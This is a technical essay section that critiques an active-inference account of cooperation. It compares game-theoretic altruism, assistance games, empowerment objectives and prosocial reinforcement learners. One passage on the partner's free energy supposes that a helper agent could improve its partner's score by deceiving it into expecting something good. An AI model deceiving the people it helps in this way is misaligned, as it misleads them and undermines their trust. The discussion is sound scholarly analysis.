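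Visibility helps only if it changes someone's behavior. With the standard payoffs, a player with λ = 0.6 cooperates even with a known defector, so seeing its partner's type doesn't protect it. If such carers made up 90% of the population, they would average 2.7 and self-interested players would average 4.6. Concern also has to be hard to fake. In the first row of the table, a selfish player who could pass as a carer would earn 5 from every real carer.

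Helmut Bester and Werner Güth showed in 1998 that visible altruism can pay even if the partner is selfish. They studied a game in which two players each choose an amount of effort. In one version, a player's payoff is:

own effort × (30 + half the partner's effort − own effort)

Two self-interested players each choose an effort of 20 and earn 400. A carer with λ = 0.25 works harder because its effort also benefits its partner. If a self-interested partner can see that it faces a carer, it works harder too, because the carer's extra effort raises the return on the partner's effort. The carer then earns 401.7, slightly more than the 400 a self-interested player would earn against the same partner, while the partner earns 418.4. Against another carer, a carer earns 421.9 and a self-interested player earns 418.4. Carers therefore earn more than self-interested players against either type of partner,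 so altruism spreads.

If the partner can't see the carer's type, it stays at an effort of 20. The carer still works harder but earns only 397.2, because its advantage came entirely from the partner's response. This advantage also depends on the game. If one player's effort lowers the return on the other's, an altruist works less to spare its partner. A partner that can see this works more, which hurts the altruist, and Bester and Güth found that selfishness is stable in such games. They didn't consider negative weights, and the same calculation favours spite when those are allowed.

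Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya generalised the question in 2007 by allowing randomly matched players to have any preferences over the outcomes of a game, not just weighted sums. When players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient, which in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual cooperation. Newcomers can invade an inefficient population by acting like everyone else towards the existing players while cooperating with each other. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, which in this game means mutual defection. Even a small chance of seeing a partner's preferences can be enough to make an inefficient equilibrium unstable.

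### Selection when partners are alike

Hidden concern can survive if players meet their own type more often than chance would allow. This happens when relatives live close together, or when people copy the habits of those around them. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull worked out in 2013 which preferences are stable under these conditions. Their answer is a player who maximises:

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the partner made the same choice

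*Homo moralis* is a player that gives some weight, κ, to what would happen if everyone acted as it does. This weight ranges from 0 to 1, and its stable value equals the degree of matching, which is roughly the extra chance that a player meets its own type. When partners are random, that extra chance is zero, so selection favours plain self-interest.

With the standard payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator scores 3 and defecting scores 5 − 4κ, so this player cooperates when κ is above 1/2. Against a defector, cooperating scores 3κ and defecting scores 1, so the player cooperates only when κ is above 1/3. Hamilton's rule applied to this game gives the same two thresholds, 1/2 for cooperators to resist defectors and 1/3 for cooperators to first spread among them.

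The preference that Alger and Weibull found never counts the partner's payoff, so it differs from the λ blend and can lead to different choices. At a matching of 0.6, selection favours a player with κ = 0.6, who cooperates with a cooperator because cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 2.6. A player who valued the partner's payoff at 0.6 of its own would defect, because cooperating would score 4.8 and defecting 5.

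## What the free-energy formulation adds

An agent could predict its partner's behavior and give weight to the partner's payoff without using the free-energy formulation. Albarracin and colleagues concede that such an agent should behave much like theirs. They write that any design that separates the forecast of the partner from the weight on the partner's outcomes should reproduce their finding that prediction alone doesn't produce cooperation but concern does.

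Instead, they claim the advantage of a "common currency". Expected free energy puts the agent's own preferences, the partner's welfare and the value of information about the partner into a single quantity, so the agent can trade them off. They accept that a reinforcement learning agent could make the same trade-offs. But its designer would have to add an exploration bonus and a term for the partner separately, whereas active inference, they say, derives both from one objective.

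### How common the currency is

Active inference doesn't derive the partner's term either, so the part about the partner is wrong. Minimising its own expected free energy gives an agent no reason to minimise someone else's. A designer has to add the partner's score and choose λ, just as in reinforcement learning.

The claim about information is stronger. Information gain does belong to the textbook definition of G, and Da Costa and colleagues argue that active inference therefore needs no ad hoc exploration bonus. But in the implementation, which scores actions by payoffs, the total is:

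G(total) = (1 − λ) G(self) + λ G(other) + G(information)

The first two terms are in points and the third is in nats. Adding them makes one nat worth one point, but the theory doesn't fix that rate. If the same game paid in cents instead of dollars, the payoffs would be 100 times larger and the agent's curiosity would hardly affect its choices. λ also doesn't multiply the information term, so an agent with λ = 0.6 would give up 2.5 of its own points for one nat, compared with 1 point at λ = 0. The more the agent cares about its partner, the more of its own payoff it would give up for information, which looks like an accident of the formula.

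In the textbook version the units match, because preferences are log-probabilities and so are also measured in nats. However, the designer still decides how sharply the preference distribution favours good outcomes, which sets how much payoff corresponds to one nat. Choosing the distribution is therefore much like choosing the size of an exploration bonus. Torresan and colleagues observe that researchers have given hardly any attention to how to specify this distribution, although it affects the balance between pursuing goals and learning.

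### An experiment that could show a difference

Removing the information term from the Prisoner's Dilemma simulations would probably change the results little, because the agent doesn't have to give up any payoff to learn about its partner. A better test would use a game in which learning about the partner means accepting a lower payoff.

Suppose a self-interested agent meets a partner whose λ is either 0 or 0.6, with equal probability. Before the main game, the agent can pay 1.5 points to give the partner a choice between keeping 1 point and handing the agent 2. A self-interested partner keeps the point. A partner with λ = 0.6 hands over the 2 points, because 0.6 × 2 is more than 0.4 × 1. The agent gets back 1 point on average, so the test loses it 0.5 points on average. The partner's choice fully reveals its λ, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

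The main game is the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 1, 3 and 2, except that the agent has to commit to one move for all rounds. A partner with λ = 0.6 hunts the stag whatever it expects the agent to do, and a self-interested partner is assumed to hunt hares. Without the test, the agent expects 2.5 points per round from either move. With it, the agent can match its partner and earn 4 or 2, which averages 3, so the test adds 0.5 points per round.

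Three kinds of agent, each always choosing the better-scoring option, would respond to the offer as follows:

| Agent | No main game | Main game of four rounds | Four rounds, all payoffs × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts payoffs, looks one step ahead | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Counts payoffs, plans to the end | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Counts payoffs and information, looks one step ahead | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

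When no main game follows, knowing the partner's λ is useless, and only the agent with the information term pays to learn it. At a precision of 4, the term would raise its chance of paying from 12% to 68%. This would show that the term changes behaviour, but not that it improves it. The term does help in the middle column, because it makes up for the agent's failure to look ahead. Multiplying all the payoffs by 10 leaves the long-range planner's decision unchanged but makes the curious agent refuse a test that is still worth paying for.

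Even this experiment would test the information term rather than active inference itself, because a reinforcement learner with a bonus of one point per nat of information would match the bottom row exactly. Da Costa and colleagues hold that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some set of predictions and preferences. If so, observing behaviour can't establish that an agent needs the free-energy formulation. The formulation is still a convenient way to write down an agent's assumptions in one place, but it doesn't provide a new route to cooperation.

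### Learning what the partner wants

The middle row of the table shows that an agent can value information without any term for it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) built a theory of helpful robots on this. In its game, a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. In the terms used here, the robot has λ = 1. The robot has a reason to learn what the human wants because it will then receive more reward, and the human has a reason to teach it.

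In their example, the human likes paperclips with weight θ and staples with weight 1 − θ. She first makes two items of her choice while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Two staples would give her 1.02, and one of each would give her 1. But a robot that sees two staples concludes that she likes staples much better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses her 0.02 at first but gains her 4.1 later, so she does better by teaching the robot than by making what she would choose on her own.

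Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A simulated human demonstrated a route, and the robot inferred the rewards from it. Demonstrations chosen to teach led to better inferences and better robot behaviour than demonstrations that collected the most reward.

This undercuts the claim that a designer who doesn't use active inference would have to add curiosity separately. It doesn't address the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, because the robot has no interests of its own and any defector could exploit it.

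Good strategies for these "assistance games" have been hard to compute. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation needed for an exact solution by an exponential factor, but early experiments still had about ten possible reward parameters or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026) gives efficient learning methods for repeated interactions that are guaranteed to approach about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best joint strategy, and proves that no efficient method can guarantee more, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) notes that planning over the robot's beliefs is still too slow to do during an interaction,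 and solves the problem exactly when one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

### Keeping the partner's options open

A helper could also act without working out what its partner wants. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose that a robot should protect a person's ability to affect the world. They measure this ability as empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions can carry to its later sensations. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart. A person who can enter any of four rooms has 2 bits of empowerment, which falls to 1 bit if a robot blocks two of the doors.

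Salge and Polani illustrate the idea with proof-of-principle scenarios. They offer it as a general guide that is secondary to the robot's main task, not as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

Concern for a partner's empowerment would give an agent no reason to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The partner can get 3 or 5 points if the agent cooperates, and 0 or 1 if it defects. Either way, the partner has two distinguishable outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Empowerment depends on how many outcomes are open to the partner, not on how good they are. The agent's choice would matter if points gave the partner further options, as money does.

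Newer work extends the idea to many people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) adds up a measure of power across a population and over time. The measure accounts for what people know about the AI agent's behaviour and what they expect from each other. The objective is meant to give the agent reasons to communicate well, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops this into a fair aggregate of power and contrasts it with assistance games, in which the agent forms beliefs about people's actual goals.

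### Rewarding learners for their partner's success

The closest alternative to the λ blend comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) gave each agent a reward of (1 − α) × its own payoff + α × its partner's, so α is the same as λ. Their agents treat the partner as part of the environment, without modelling it, and learn by trial and error which actions bring reward.

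In one of their Stag Hunts, two agents that hunt together get 2 each and an agent that forages gets 1. An agent that hunts alone gets a lower payoff, which Peysakhovich and Lerer varied. If that payoff is −2, an agent should hunt when it thinks its partner will hunt with a probability above:

(3 − 3α)/4

A selfish agent prefers to hunt when it believes the probability that its partner will hunt is above 0.75. For a prosocial agent with α = 0.5, this threshold falls to 0.375 because the agent also cares that its partner would suffer from hunting alone.

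When Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents, making one prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. In groups of five, the effect of a single prosocial agent depended on who played with whom. It greatly improved the group's chance of ending up hunting when it was at the centre of a star-shaped network, but had little influence when everyone played with everyone. In a game where the player who worked least determined the whole group's success, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

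They found similar benefits in grid games and a version of the video game Pong, where agents learned from the raw image and cooperation was a pattern of behaviour rather than a single action. But they warned that a partner could exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma. They also noted that counting others' rewards can slow learning, because it adds variation that the agent's actions barely affect.

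*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) uses guilt (a dislike of being ahead of others) and envy (a dislike of being behind) in place of a fixed weight. Its agents play public goods games and games with a shared resource that they can exhaust. Agents that felt guilt kept up cooperation better than ordinary learners. In one group of five, two agents consistently cleaned up waste for everyone's benefit. Guilt worked only if enough of the population felt it, whereas a few envious agents could bring about cooperation by punishing defectors.

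Guilt stopped helping when the experimenters delayed the extra reward, so part of its effect came from giving the learner an immediate signal about an action whose consequences would arrive much later. An agent that plans with a correct model wouldn't need this signal. Comparisons between frameworks therefore need care, because the same social term can work for different reasons in a learner and in a planner.

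### The partner's free energy as welfare

All of these approaches need a measure of how well the partner is doing. Albarracin and colleagues describe theirs as the partner's expected free energy but compute it as the partner's negative expected payoff. This simplification avoids a strange consequence of the full definition, under which the partner would also count as doing better when it expects to learn something.

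Suppose that, in the T-shaped maze, a helper can either give its partner the reward outright or hide the reward and show the partner a cue to where it is. A guaranteed reward has a pragmatic value of ln 3 and gives the partner no information, so the partner's G for that step is −1.099. For the cue, G is −1.386, and half of that comes from information. A helper that minimises its partner's G over one step would therefore hide the reward. Few people would say that someone is better off for having more to find out, although some do enjoy a puzzle.

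The full definition also has to specify whose beliefs count. If the partner's beliefs count, a helper could improve the partner's score by deceiving it into expecting something good. If the helper's beliefs count, the helper may override a partner that knows its own situation better.

The helper could also be wrong about what the partner wants. Albarracin and colleagues' particle filter can't detect that an outcome is worth more or less to the partner than its value in the payoff table. In an assistance game, the robot treats what outcomes are worth to the partner as the unknown.

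### Comparing two agents' scales

Suppose the agent does know which outcomes its partner prefers, and in what proportions. It still needs to know how much the partner's points are worth compared with its own. If each of the partner's points counts k times as much, the agent's gain from cooperating is:

−(1 − λ)(1 + p) + λk(4 − p)

Here p is again the predicted chance that the partner cooperates. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 + p and raises the partner's by 4 − p. At k = 1 this is the familiar 5λ − p − 1. Setting the gain to zero gives the threshold:

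λ = (1 + p) / (1 + p + k(4 − p))

| Value of the partner's points (k) | λ needed if partner defects | λ needed if partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Doubling the partner's scale lowers the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator from 0.40 to 0.25. At a precision of 4, an agent with λ = 0.3 that is sure its partner will cooperate would go from cooperating in 12% of rounds to 83%, even though its concern for the partner has not changed. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret unless the scales are also specified.

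Writing preferences as probabilities does not fix how strong they are, even though every distribution has to sum to one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the best outcome has a probability of about 0.862, and doubling all the payoffs raises this to 0.982. Both distributions are valid and rank the outcomes in the same order.

An agent also can't tell from its partner's choices whether the partner wants things twice as much or chooses twice as consistently. The softmax multiplies payoffs by precision, so a self-interested partner with doubled payoffs and half the precision makes exactly the same choices. With the payoff table fixed, the particle filter would attribute any difference in how much the partner wants things entirely to precision.

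A designer can adopt a convention, such as scoring each player's best outcome as 1 and their worst as 0. This is reasonable in a symmetric game, but it would treat a choice between two desserts as mattering as much as a choice between two medical treatments. Asking partners how much they care gives them a reason to exaggerate. Empowerment is measured in bits for everyone, which makes it easier to add up, but one bit of choice may matter far more to one person than to another. A common unit therefore leaves open how to weigh one agent's welfare against another's, which was already the objection to Edgeworth's sum of utilities.

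### Beyond two players and four outcomes

The simulations are also very small. An agent planning H rounds ahead compares 2^H plans, which is 8 for three rounds but more than a million for 20. On a grid where an agent can move in four directions or stay put, ten steps give nearly 10 million plans. With ten players, a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma would have 1,024 joint outcomes instead of four. Albarracin and colleagues suggest searching only the promising plans, training a neural network to estimate their value, or planning in larger steps.

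The short horizons limit what the simulations can show about foresight. In the revised runs with equally caring agents, Albarracin and colleagues add up the scores over the horizon. Averaging therefore can't explain the small drop in cooperation at λ = 0.4, although a calculation that assumed averaging came close to the reported figure. They attribute the drop to the partner hardly responding, which fits the correlation between one agent's move and its partner's next move (−0.076 at λ = 0.3 and −0.010 at λ = 0.7).

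The agents also share the same kind of model, with the same states and payoffs. An agent would find it much harder to predict and help a partner that divided the world differently or wanted things the agent's model didn't include. Albarracin and colleagues name agents with dissimilar models as the eventual goal.

They propose to get there in three stages:

1. Grid worlds in which agents gather resources and choose their partners. Defection would be a pattern of behaviour and not a single labelled move.
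2. Communication tasks in which one agent knows something the other doesn't, and they have to agree on what they are referring to.
3. Continuous environments in which agents constantly perceive and respond to each other.

They think their current design could handle the first two, but that the third needs a model with continuous states. They also suggest public goods games, negotiation and cooperative games with people.

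The grid worlds would mostly show whether active inference can match reinforcement learners with social rewards, which were already playing such games in 2017 and 2018. Letting agents choose their partners would add something, because an agent with a high λ could then leave a defector without having to stop caring about it. Researchers have already applied active inference outside matrix games. Albarracin and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Matsumura and colleagues in which robots take each other's expected free energy into account as they navigate, though the model doesn't address exploitation.

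The communication tasks would be a better test of the common currency. An agent could ask a question, wait for an answer or act on a guess, so what it learned would depend on its actions. Researchers could then compare agents that have the information term with agents that lack it, and with a planner that values information only for its later use.
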